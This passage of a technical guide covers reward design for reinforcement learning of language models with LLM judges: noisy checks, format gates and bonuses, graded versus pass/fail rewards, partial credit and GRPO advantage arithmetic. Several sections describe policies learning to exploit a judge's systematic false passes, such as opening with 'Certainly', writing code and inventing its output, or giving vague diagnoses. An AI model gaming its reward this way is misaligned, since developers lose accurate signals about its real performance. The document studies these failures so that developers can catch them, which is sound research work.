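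In theory, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, provided that 1 − a − b stays positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by adding errors to an accurate check on Python coding tasks. The results broadly agreed, but the kind of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that when 1 − a − b was 0.3, the final score was 16.0 if most errors were false fails and 14.6 if most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

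Some models tolerate far more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training on accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

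### Cheap judges on medical, legal and financial questions

If training tolerates this much error, an inexpensive judge may be good enough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested this with real judges. They screened 52 models and used 12 as judges to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. The judges marked each response against a list of criteria. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained policies and served as the standard for the judges' accuracy. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard medical questions. F1 combines the share of the judge's "criterion met" verdicts that were correct with the share of met criteria that the judge found.

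| Judge used in training | Accuracy | F1 | Policy's final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| None (before training) | | | 0.16 |

Averaged over the three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored about one point out of 100 below the best result. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 at its more careful settings. The cheap judge did about as well as the other candidates, including some expensive models. But no policy trained on rewards from the three leading models, so the experiment can't show that the cheap judge is as good as they are.

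"Accuracy" here means agreement with other language models. All three models gave the same verdict on 81.5% of criteria, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be several percent.

The Qwen3 8B judge had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it ended at half its starting score. Plesner and colleagues could not establish why. Self-judging can't fully explain the drop, because training with the same judge also left the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter policies below their starting scores, though they belong to the judge's own model family. The judge also returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria during screening, which may have contributed.

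With that judge excluded, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores explained by the choice of judge. A judge's consistency in regrading the same response accounted for less than 1%. Screening is therefore worthwhile and can rule out a judge like LFM2 24B, but it would not have caught the worst judge in this experiment.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The policy cannot exploit random errors in the judge's grades, but if the judge passes every response with a particular feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature.

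Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the correct answer. Their two models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% when the check was accurate. Moderate random errors in the check mostly delayed this improvement, as did systematic rejection of correct answers. For example, when the check rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

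False passes tied to a feature of the response did much more damage. In one run, the check passed any response containing the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the accurate check. In another run, the word was "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

With "Certainly", the model began its responses with the word and still did the arithmetic. Eventually nearly every response passed, and learning stalled. With "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Responses with code were already less often correct, so rewarding them trained the model away from correct arithmetic.

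Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have if the rewards were accurate. When the trigger is common, a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse, and a positive one usually leads to a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, because the policy comes to favor right answers before it learns to use the trigger.

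The error rate before training did not predict the outcome. In one version, the check accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum, and accuracy stopped improving early. When the researchers accepted only answers on one side of the true sum, the check passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final result was worse, probably because the policy learned to miss in that direction. A medical judge that accepts overly general diagnoses but rejects overly specific ones could have a similar effect. It would pass "heart disease" when the answer was "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", and the policy could learn to be vague.

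### When a cheap judge is enough

Plesner and colleagues did not test for errors that a policy could exploit. They also trained for only about 100 rounds on the medical questions and 50 on the others. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew to nearly the maximum length, and the experiment could not show whether the added text was useful detail or padding that the judges happened to reward. So their result does not contradict that of Egashira and colleagues. An inaccurate judge can still train a good policy if its errors are scattered or depend on something the policy can't readily produce.

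The number of verdicts behind each reward probably matters too. The tasks in Plesner and colleagues' experiment had 11 to 18 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict usually changed the reward only a little. For a one-phrase diagnosis, a single verdict determines the whole reward. This may partly explain why experiments by Yan and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, suggest that judges need to be more accurate. Those experiments used reference answers and one verdict per response. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

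Developers should therefore read the false passes as well as count them. Twenty false passes with nothing in common are tolerable noise in a large test. But if fifteen of them are vague diagnoses, or open with the same confident phrase, the policy may learn to exploit the pattern, and the judge needs a better prompt or a replacement even if its overall error rate is low.

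## Format: gate, bonus or no reward at all

A judge can grade a diagnosis fairly only if it can identify which part of the response is the diagnosis. A model that reasons at length may consider several conditions before settling on one, so developers ask for a fixed structure and check it with code. Deciding what reward to give a response that fails the check is harder, especially when its answer is right.

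### What a format check tests

Most format checks look for tags, short markers that open and close each part of a response. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on mathematics problems using many response formats in the same run. In a typical format, a response earned 0.25 for each of four tags that appeared exactly once. The code ignored the order of the tags because the models learned the right order without a reward for it.

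Some tags also have a practical function. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer factual questions by writing its own search queries and the results it expected a search engine to return. The reasoning, queries, results and final answer each had their own tags. The trained model can also work with a real search engine, but software then has to find the query by its tags, so no search takes place if they are missing.

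A check on the final answer usually requires the response to contain exactly one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives code that reads a mathematics answer from a marked box and returns nothing if the response contains no box or more than one. The same rule is useful when the answer is a diagnosis. Without it, a response could put "atrial fibrillation" in one answer block and "pulmonary embolism" in another, and a judge might pass it because one of them matches the reference answer.

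Some developers also check which language the model writes in, as DeepSeek did for R1. A rule that rejects any character outside the Latin alphabet would fail the correct answer "β-thalassemia", but a rule based on the share of words in the target language would probably pass it.

None of these checks looks at the content. A response with nothing at all between its reasoning tags can still pass a tag count.

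Code that checks answers also enforces part of the format, because a response scores zero if the code can't find an answer in it, even without a separate format reward. A judge can usually find and grade the answer wherever it appears, so developers who use a judge have to decide how a broken format affects the reward.

Reward designers also have to choose what the judge reads. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare only HuatuoGPT-o1's final response with the reference answer, leaving out the reasoning before it. This keeps the judge from crediting a medical condition that the model considered and then rejected. The approach works only if the output clearly separates the reasoning from the answer.

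### Four formulas

Let f be 1 if a response keeps the format and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if the judge passes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Four common designs are:

gate: R = f × c

bonus: R = c + w × f

ladder: R = f × (s + (1 − s) × c)

penalty: R = c − w × (1 − f)

The gate rewards a response only if it follows the required format and its answer passes. The bonus adds w for correct structure, whether or not the answer is right. The ladder has three levels: 1 for a right answer in the required format, s for a wrong answer in that format, and 0 for any response that breaks the format. The penalty subtracts w for a broken format.

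In GRPO, the penalty and the bonus are equivalent because their formulas differ only by the constant w, which doesn't affect the advantages. Another kind of penalty gives every response with broken formatting −1, whatever its answer. The possible rewards are then 1, 0 and −1, which after normalization form a ladder with s = 0.5.

These are the advantages that the six responses to the clinical question would get under each design, with a grade of 4 or more still counting as a pass:

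| Response | Format | Grade passes? | No format reward | Bonus, w = 0.2 | Ladder, s = 0.1 | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | kept | yes | +1.00 | +1.11 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| B | kept | yes | +1.00 | +1.11 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| C | kept | no | −1.00 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.71 |
| D | kept | no | −1.00 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.71 |
| E | broken | yes | +1.00 | +0.72 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| F | broken | no | −1.00 | −1.24 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

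Response E shows the difference most clearly. With the bonus, it earns 1 for its answer and 0 for its format. The group mean is 0.63, so its advantage is +0.72, and training makes the whole response more likely, including its broken format. Under the gate, its advantage is −0.71, so training makes its sound reasoning less likely along with the broken format.

Both results follow correctly from the formula. The bonus keeps more of the information about correctness, while the gate puts more pressure on format. The average advantage of the three right answers is higher than that of the three wrong ones by 1.97 with the bonus and 1.41 with the gate. The average advantage of responses that keep the format is higher than that of responses that break it by 0.39 with the bonus and 1.06 with the gate.

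A larger format bonus lowers E's advantage, which in this group stays positive until w reaches 0.75. At w = 1, the equal weighting that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, E gets −0.24, the same as C and D. A right answer in the wrong format then earns the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format, which few developers of a medical model would choose.

### HuatuoGPT-o1's ladder

Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1 with a three-level reward: 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer, and 0 for a response that did not reason before answering. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction. The step from 0 to 0.1 is a ninth of the step from 0.1 to 1, and PPO largely preserves that proportion. This holds even when PPO code rescales advantages, because it usually does so over a whole batch of questions.

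GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which can remove the difference in size between the format bonus and the reward for a correct answer. In a group of eight wrong answers, four with reasoning and four without, the rewards are 0.1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In a group where all eight responses keep the format and four are right, the rewards are 1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The policy gets as strong a push for reasoning before a wrong diagnosis as for reaching the right one.

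A smaller s doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward. Even with s = 0.001, the group of wrong answers still gets +1 and −1. The intended proportion returns only when a group also contains a right answer in the required format, as in the table, where C and F differ by just 0.22.

If the policy answers 10% of questions correctly, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and any variation in format in those groups produces a full-strength signal. Even if only one of the eight wrong answers breaks the format, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The bonus has the same problem.

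Two changes to the training code reduce it. The first subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Olmo 3* does, which leaves advantages of only +0.05 and −0.05 in the evenly split group. The second discards groups in which every answer is wrong. These groups have to be found by correctness score alone, because their total rewards vary with format and a filter on totals would miss them. But discarding them also removes the help that a ladder gives a policy that hasn't learned the format yet.

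Chen and colleagues tried the same ladder with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group and, in its standard form, does not divide by the standard deviation. Averaged over five sets of medical test questions, reinforcement learning added 2.7 points with RLOO and 3.6 with PPO, so the ladder can work with a group-based method. They did not run GRPO, so the size of the distortion there is unknown. It would probably have been small for this model, which had already learned from 20,000 examples to reason before answering.

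### What a gate costs at the start

A gate removes the most reward signal at the start of training, when the policy may rarely produce the required structure. Suppose that 5% of its responses follow the format and 40% of its answers are right regardless of format. Under the gate, only 2% of responses earn a reward. In a group of eight responses, there is an 85% chance (0.98^8) that none earns a reward, which leaves the group with no reward signal.

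With a ladder, a response earns something for keeping the format alone. The chance that no response in the group keeps it, which leaves the group without a signal, is 0.95^8, or 66%. The chance is the same with a bonus if the developers extract answers strictly, so that a response with a broken format earns nothing. If a judge instead grades every answer it can find, a bonus leaves only about 1% of groups without a signal.

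The differences shrink quickly as the policy learns the format. This table shows the share of groups of eight with no reward signal, still assuming that 40% of answers are right:

| Responses that keep the format | Gate | Ladder, or bonus with strict extraction | Bonus with every answer graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 85% | 66% | 1% |
| 50% | 17% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

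The ladder's advantage in the first row is smaller than it looks, because the whole difference between 85% and 66% comes from groups that teach the policy only about format. In these groups, which make up 19% of the total, at least one response follows the format, but every response that follows it is wrong. With either design, 15% of groups reward a right answer in the required format.

Training can continue even when 85% of groups have no signal. In a batch of 128 questions, the size Lu and colleagues used, about 19 groups would still have a signal under the gate. A single passing response among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces both its format and its answer. Training is more likely to stall when almost no responses pass. If only one response in a thousand earned a reward, about one group in the batch would have a signal.

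Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model's ability. A format bonus would have raised the total reward as the layout improved, but the answers would still have been wrong.

Another of Verma's runs did fail because of format, in a sense. The task was an arithmetic puzzle, and the developers limited responses to 256 tokens. Every response was cut off at that limit, so none could pass the check. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Before changing the reward, developers should therefore check that the token limit is long enough for the policy to close its tags.

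### Teaching the format first

The most dependable remedy is a supervised warm-up, in which the model imitates examples in the required format before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 examples because they also wanted to teach the model to question and correct its own reasoning. Teaching the format alone takes far fewer. Verma reports that next-token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3% during a warm-up on a few hundred worked solutions.

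That figure can be misleading, because the model is given the correct earlier text when it predicts each token. Writing a whole response unaided is harder, and one early mistake can break the structure. Verma recommends having the model generate complete responses after the warm-up and checking that code can parse them.

The choice of warm-up examples may also affect how much reinforcement learning improves a model. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added 1.1 points on medical benchmarks after examples that contained only answers, 2.6 after examples with brief reasoning, and 3.6 after examples with long, self-correcting reasoning. This is a good argument for requiring reasoning before the answer, but it does not show that a format reward is necessary, since the examples had already taught the format.

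Developers can also write part of the format themselves. In some of their formats, Lu and colleagues started each response with the opening reasoning tag, so the model had to produce only the other three tags, each worth a third of the format reward. They report that this made training converge faster. Developers then have to start responses the same way when people use the finished model.

If a warm-up isn't possible, a temporary bonus can teach the format before a gate takes over. It is simpler to switch the bonus off when, for instance, 90% of responses keep the format, than to lower w gradually. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a group where every answer is wrong gets the same advantages at w = 0.05 as at 0.2, so the bonus keeps its full effect there until w is exactly zero. Without the division, lowering w gradually has the intended effect.

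The last remedy is to make the parser, the code that splits a response into its parts, more lenient. Some of the format checks in *PrAg-PO* count a tag only if it has line breaks in the right places. When the checks are part of a bonus, a missing line break removes a quarter of the format reward, but in a gate that required full marks, it would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. A parser for a gate should ignore spacing and capitalization, and it can accept a missing final tag if the answer is complete.

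Leniency about which text counts as the answer is riskier. Verma describes an evaluation in which a model used its entire 512-token limit on reasoning. The code found no boxed answer and took a number from the working, which made the model look much worse than it was. After the team allowed longer responses, turned off the separate reasoning stage and accepted only boxed answers, the model scored 90.5%. In training, the same fallback would have rewarded or penalized numbers that the model never gave as its answer. A judge that reads the entire response can make a similar error by treating a condition that the policy mentioned and ruled out as part of its answer.

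### What the experiments found

The published advice conflicts. Verma warns that a separate format reward can rise to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, because a model can learn to put an answer in a box long before it can solve the problem. Verma describes this as the most common complaint in online discussions of such training, and recommends multiplying the format and correctness scores so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns no more than a badly formatted one. Verma presents this as a general pattern, without naming a model or giving the length of a run, and code can check every task in the book.

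The pattern is believable, but a gate may not fix it. Once every response earns the bonus, the bonus no longer affects GRPO's advantages, so it cannot be keeping accuracy at zero. If all the answers are wrong, a gate gives every response a reward of zero, and the policy still learns nothing. The gate does prevent the earlier stage, in which wrong answers get positive advantages for their layout. It also makes the failure visible, because the total reward stays flat, but plotting format and correctness separately would show the failure under any design.

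Verma also acknowledges the opposite danger, that making other rewards depend on correctness can again leave a run with no signal if almost every response scores near zero on correctness. To address this, Verma suggests a supervised warm-up, partial credit for answers and easier questions at the start.

Lu and colleagues seem to recommend a bonus rather than a gate. They write that simple additive format rewards often gave the best results and that conditional rules or complicated pattern matching could reduce accuracy. Their one example is a rule that gave no format reward to a response with more than 70 characters after the boxed answer. They meant it to stop the model from adding gibberish, but it could make training collapse early. Seventy characters is about a dozen words, so a response could lose its format reward for one closing sentence, just as it would for a page of gibberish.

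This advice is mainly about how to calculate f. "Additive" fits their practice of adding up points for each tag, and their example of a harmful rule is a restrictive one inside the format score. They give no accuracy figures for the comparison and did not test a gate against a bonus. A gate with a simple, forgiving check would fit their findings.

Lu and colleagues also tested training without any format reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model saw the same mixture of 13 prompt templates but was rewarded only for correct answers. It largely ignored the requested formats, and its training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the format rewards, its accuracy was higher throughout and peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 steps. Lu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the more varied reasoning that comes from following many templates. The result is therefore weak evidence for rewarding a single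 fixed format, which is the usual case in a judged task.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *STVG-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch a video and identify which object a description refers to and when the event takes place. The reward was an unweighted sum of three parts, each worth up to 1. These were the overlap between the predicted and true time spans, the correct object number, and the format. Removing the format part left the training curves nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model could already produce the tags. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward, so a part that every response earns cancels out.

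Large gains from a whole training run don't show how much the format reward contributed. Fan and colleagues combined format rewards with a rule-based check of the answer, and their models outperformed earlier ones that had trained with outside sources of search results. But the source of the search results differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TPRU*, raised a model's accuracy on questions about the order of images from 50.33% to 75.70%. This gain over the original model reflects new training data as well as the entire reward.

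Code could check the answers in all of these experiments, whether they were numbers, short facts, object labels or the order of some pictures, which limits how far the results apply to training with a judge. When Lu and colleagues removed the format reward, a partial gate remained, because their code still extracted the final answer from a box and a response without a box could not earn the correctness reward. With a judge that reads the whole response, removing the format reward would remove the format requirement completely. HuatuoGPT-o1 is the only model here that was trained with a judge, and Chen and colleagues did not vary its format reward.

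Before training on a judged task, the most useful thing to measure is how often the policy already follows the format. A few hundred sampled responses are enough. At around 90%, a gate leaves few groups without a signal and saves money, because the judge doesn't grade responses that fail the format check. At 5%, a short warm-up helps more than a carefully tuned bonus. Either way, developers should read some of the responses that the check rejects. If many contain a correct diagnosis and a trivial layout error, the parser is too strict, and the gate is adding false fails that testing the judge would not reveal.

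## Keeping the judge's grades or cutting them to pass/fail

After a response passes the format check, developers have to turn the judge's opinion of the answer into a number. In the six-response example, the pass/fail cutoff at 4 removed the difference between a 5 and a 4, and between a 2 and a 1. Keeping those differences helps if a higher grade means a better answer, but does harm if the grade measures something else.

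### From a judgment to a reward

The simplest design asks the judge a yes/no question and turns the answer into 1 or 0. Su and colleagues had the judge compare the last line of each response with the reference answer. Their prompt set a strict standard for passing by telling the judge to answer no if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Developers who want a more lenient standard have to reword the prompt and test the judge again.

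If the judge gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, developers can choose a pass threshold afterwards and try several on the same grades. They can also skip the threshold and use the score itself as the reward. On a scale from 1 to 5, the formula (g − 1)/4 converts a grade g into a reward of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Even a yes/no judge can supply a graded reward, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible word before it produces one. Su and colleagues' soft reward is

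R = P(yes) if the judge answers yes

R = 1 − P(no) if the judge answers no

R = 0 if the judge answers anything else

P(yes) and P(no) normally add up to almost 1, so the reward is close to P(yes) whichever word the judge outputs. Like VeriFree's reward, this one removes sampling noise, in this case from the judge's verdict.

The same method works for grades. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, multiply each possible grade by the probability the judge gives it and add the results to get an average grade. Suppose a judge gives one response a 20% chance of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another response 40%, 55% and 5% for the same grades. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.10 and 3.65.

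Kwok and colleagues compared ways of scoring pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, where one attempt in each pair had succeeded and the other had failed. A judge that gave single grades tied 27% of its comparisons. Using the probabilities of 20 grades instead of one to compute the score raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 separate gradings raised that share from 74.7% to 77.4%, but required 16 times as many judge calls. As a reward for GRPO on mathematics problems, the method was only about 1.1 times as sample-efficient as a sparse reward.

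Token probabilities probably carry less information when the judge reasons at length before it grades, because the reasoning has usually settled the grade by then. Repeated grading still works, though it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### What moving the threshold does

In the six-response example, only A passes with a threshold of 5. A's advantage is +2.24, while B, a good answer with a grade of 4, gets −0.45, the same as D, the worst answer in the group. With a threshold of 2, B and C also pass, and C gets the same advantage as A, +1.

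The threshold also determines how often a group has any effect on training. A group gives no reward signal when its responses all pass or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size and p is each response's chance of passing. For a group of eight, this is 0.8% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, so very strict and very lenient thresholds both leave many groups without a signal.

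Moving the threshold changes p. Suppose that on one hard question, the judge gives 50% of the policy's responses a 1, 25% a 2, 15% a 3, 7% a 4 and 3% a 5. These are the results for groups of eight:

| Reward | Responses that pass | Groups with no signal | Unequal pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at 5 | 3% | 78% | 9% |
| Pass at 4 or more | 10% | 43% | 27% |
| Pass at 3 or more | 25% | 10% | 57% |
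| Pass at 2 or more | 50% | 0.8% | 76% |
| Grade kept | | 0.4% | 100% |

The last column uses a measure from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, who trained a judge for computer-generated images. They take two random responses of unequal quality and ask how often the reward gives the better one the higher score. If the reward is the share of requirements that an image meets, this always happens. If only an image that meets every requirement earns a reward, the better one scores higher with probability

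2q(1 − q) / (1 − Σ qₖ²)

where qₖ is the share of images that meet exactly k requirements and q is the share that meet all of them. The other pairs tie, because both images fail. The same reasoning covers the lower thresholds in the table, with q replaced by the share of responses that pass.

This proof assumes that the judge is right about every requirement, so it shows what a threshold discards when the grades are perfect. It also assumes that every difference in quality is worth learning. A threshold of 2 is the best of the four by the table's measures, but if a 2 means "wrong diagnosis, sensible reasoning", that threshold gives those wrong diagnoses the same reward as right ones.

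Verma describes a run in which the bar for passing was too high. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the policy did not change. The run appeared to be making so little progress that the team drafted an order to stop it. But the model was learning from the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48.

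The bar in Bansal and colleagues' search experiment was probably too low. A rewritten query passed if the answer appeared in the top ten results, which already happened for 83% of the original questions. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups of rewrites, while in 18% every rewrite failed. If the two figures describe similar groups, every rewrite passed in about three quarters of them. Training with this reward produced a rewriter that put the answer in the top three results 67.96% of the time. Prompting a model with a few examples achieved 67.90%, and using the original questions achieved 71.91%. Counting only the top three results as a pass would have made rewards differ within more groups, without any graded score.

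### The six responses with their grades kept

Here are the six responses again, with (g − 1)/4 as the reward for a response that keeps the format and 0 for one that doesn't:

| Response | Format | Judge's grade | Graded reward | Advantage, graded | Advantage, pass at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | kept | 5 | 1.00 | +1.67 | +1.41 |
| B | kept | 4 | 0.75 | +1.04 | +1.41 |
| C | kept | 2 | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.71 |
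| D | kept | 1 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| E | broken | 5 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| F | broken | 2 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.71 |

Training now favors A over B and pushes C down much less than D. If C named the right organ but the wrong disease, this ranking may help the policy move toward the right answer. The grades don't change E's reward, because the format gate still cancels it.

Keeping the grades also lets wrong answers get a positive advantage. Suppose all six answers to a harder question are wrong, and the judge gives one of them a 2 and the rest a 1. The 2 gets an advantage of +2.24, as large as a lone correct answer would get under pass/fail. With a pass threshold of 4, all six would fail and the group would have no effect on training. So the value of the graded reward depends on whether a 2 is closer to the right diagnosis than a 1 or only better written.

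A pass threshold of 4 hides noise in the judge's grades between 4 and 5, but it magnifies noise between 3 and 4, which moves the reward from 0 to 1. If the grades are kept, every one-point change moves the reward by 0.25. GRPO then magnifies that change when it divides by the standard deviation, if the answers in the group are otherwise equal.

Token probabilities make this worse because they almost never tie exactly. If P(yes) is 0.99 for five correct answers and 0.97 for a sixth, the sixth gets a normalized advantage of −2.24, although the judge would almost certainly pass it. Rounding the scores to the nearest tenth would make all six equal.

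### Su and colleagues' comparison

Su and colleagues compared pass/fail and soft rewards on their mathematics and college-level questions. They used three training methods that differ mainly in the baseline they measure each reward against. The rule's pass/fail reward was the containment check, and its soft reward was the Jaccard score. For the two judges, with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, the soft reward was the token probability. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the trained model answered correctly.

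| Training method | Source of reward | Mathematics, pass/fail | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, pass/fail | Many subjects, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | Rule | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE | 72B judge | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B judge | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | Rule | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B judge | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
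| REINFORCE++ | 7B judge | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | Rule | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| RLOO | 72B judge | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B judge | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Before training, the model scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the mixed subjects.

With the rule, the soft reward did worse than pass/fail in all six comparisons. On mathematics, models trained with it scored 10 to 16 points lower, and the one trained with REINFORCE ended below its starting score. Su and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Jaccard score's penalty for extra words. Much of the difference between one Jaccard score and another comes from wording, so the finer reward mostly trained the model on wording.

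With the judges, choosing between soft and pass/fail rewards made almost no difference on mathematics. The largest gap was 0.8 points, and the average gap was 0.2 points in favor of pass/fail. Su and colleagues think P(yes) was close to 0 or 1 for most mathematics answers, which would make the soft reward nearly the same as a pass/fail reward.

On the mixed subjects, the soft reward did better in four of six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and worse in the two with REINFORCE++, by 0.1 and 1.5. The average gain was 1.7 points. Su and colleagues attribute the gain to lower, more cautious scores for ambiguous answers. With 6,000 test questions, the larger gaps are too big to come from the choice of questions, but the effect of the soft reward depends on the training method. The table has only one result for each combination, and two runs with the same settings could differ by a point or two.

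These results also don't show what would happen with GRPO, because Su and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation over a whole batch, which keeps a difference of 0.02 between two correct answers small.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, what a score measured also mattered more than how many levels it had. Only the rewards that included a judge's marks clearly improved the search results. The judge gave 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria that experts had helped to write. Top-three success stayed between 73.6% and 74.0% whether those marks made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the total reward.

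### When partial credit helps

For a task with several requirements, the judge can pass or fail the whole response, or the reward can be partial credit equal to the share of requirements met. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) worked out when partial credit brings the reward closer to the truth. They used prompts with requirements that code could check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, so they could measure the judge's errors exactly.

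When the smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave one verdict on the whole response, it accepted only 47.7% of the responses that met every requirement and rejected 66.2% of the others. It did better when it judged one requirement at a time, correctly identifying 87.3% of the met requirements and 71.7% of the unmet ones.

In Dash and colleagues' analysis, the ideal reward is 1 for a response that meets every requirement and 0 for any other. The error is the average squared distance from that ideal. For a prompt with three requirements, their formulas and measured rates give these errors, assuming that the judge's mistakes on different requirements are independent:

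| Requirements met | Ideal reward | Error with one verdict | Error with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Partial credit is much more accurate for complete responses, because averaging three verdicts reduces the effect of a single mistake. It is less accurate for near misses, the responses it is supposed to help with. How much this matters depends on the task. A summary that follows two of three instructions is more useful than one that follows none, so some reward is reasonable, but a prescription with the right drug and the wrong dose may be worse than no prescription.

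The training results also depended on the judge. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, partial credit raised the score to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a single verdict. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict did slightly better, with 85.6% against 85.0%. Each trained score is the best of several runs with different learning rates, so the 0.6-point gap is too small to mean much. Partial credit seems to help most when the judge is unreliable on whole responses.

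Dash and colleagues also describe a compromise for a policy that acts as its own judge. A complete response gets a reward of 1, and an incomplete one gets the share of requirements it meets multiplied by a constant, β. When a group contains both kinds, a small β keeps the rewards for nearly complete responses well below 1. But if every response in the group is incomplete, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β, just as it cancels the size of a format bonus when every answer is wrong.

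### A steady reward and falling accuracy

Verma reports a case in which a continuous reward hid a decline. As a model learned to answer questions with a search tool, its reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma describes the reward in one place as F1, a word-overlap score that combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. "Chronic ventricular tachycardia" scores 0.67 against "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", although it names a different condition. The average reward is 0.50 if 26.8% of answers are exact and the rest average 0.32, but also if only 19.9% are exact and the rest average 0.38. A policy could therefore give fewer exact answers and keep the same average reward if its other answers overlapped slightly more with the references.

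Elsewhere, Verma blames the decline on the reward being a sum of several terms, which let the model improve on the easier ones, such as using fewer searches, while its answers got worse. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from this case how much of the decline came from partial credit. But the case does show that an average graded reward is a poor measure of accuracy, so developers need to track the share of fully correct answers separately.

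Verma generally advises using a pass/fail reward when the task has a definite right answer and the policy already succeeds sometimes. A continuous reward makes more sense when every attempt fails, or when code can measure the distance to the goal directly, such as the overlap between a predicted box and the true one in a picture. A judge's grade for a diagnosis is a less direct measure, so a pass/fail reward fits most clinical questions better.

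### What a pass rate hides

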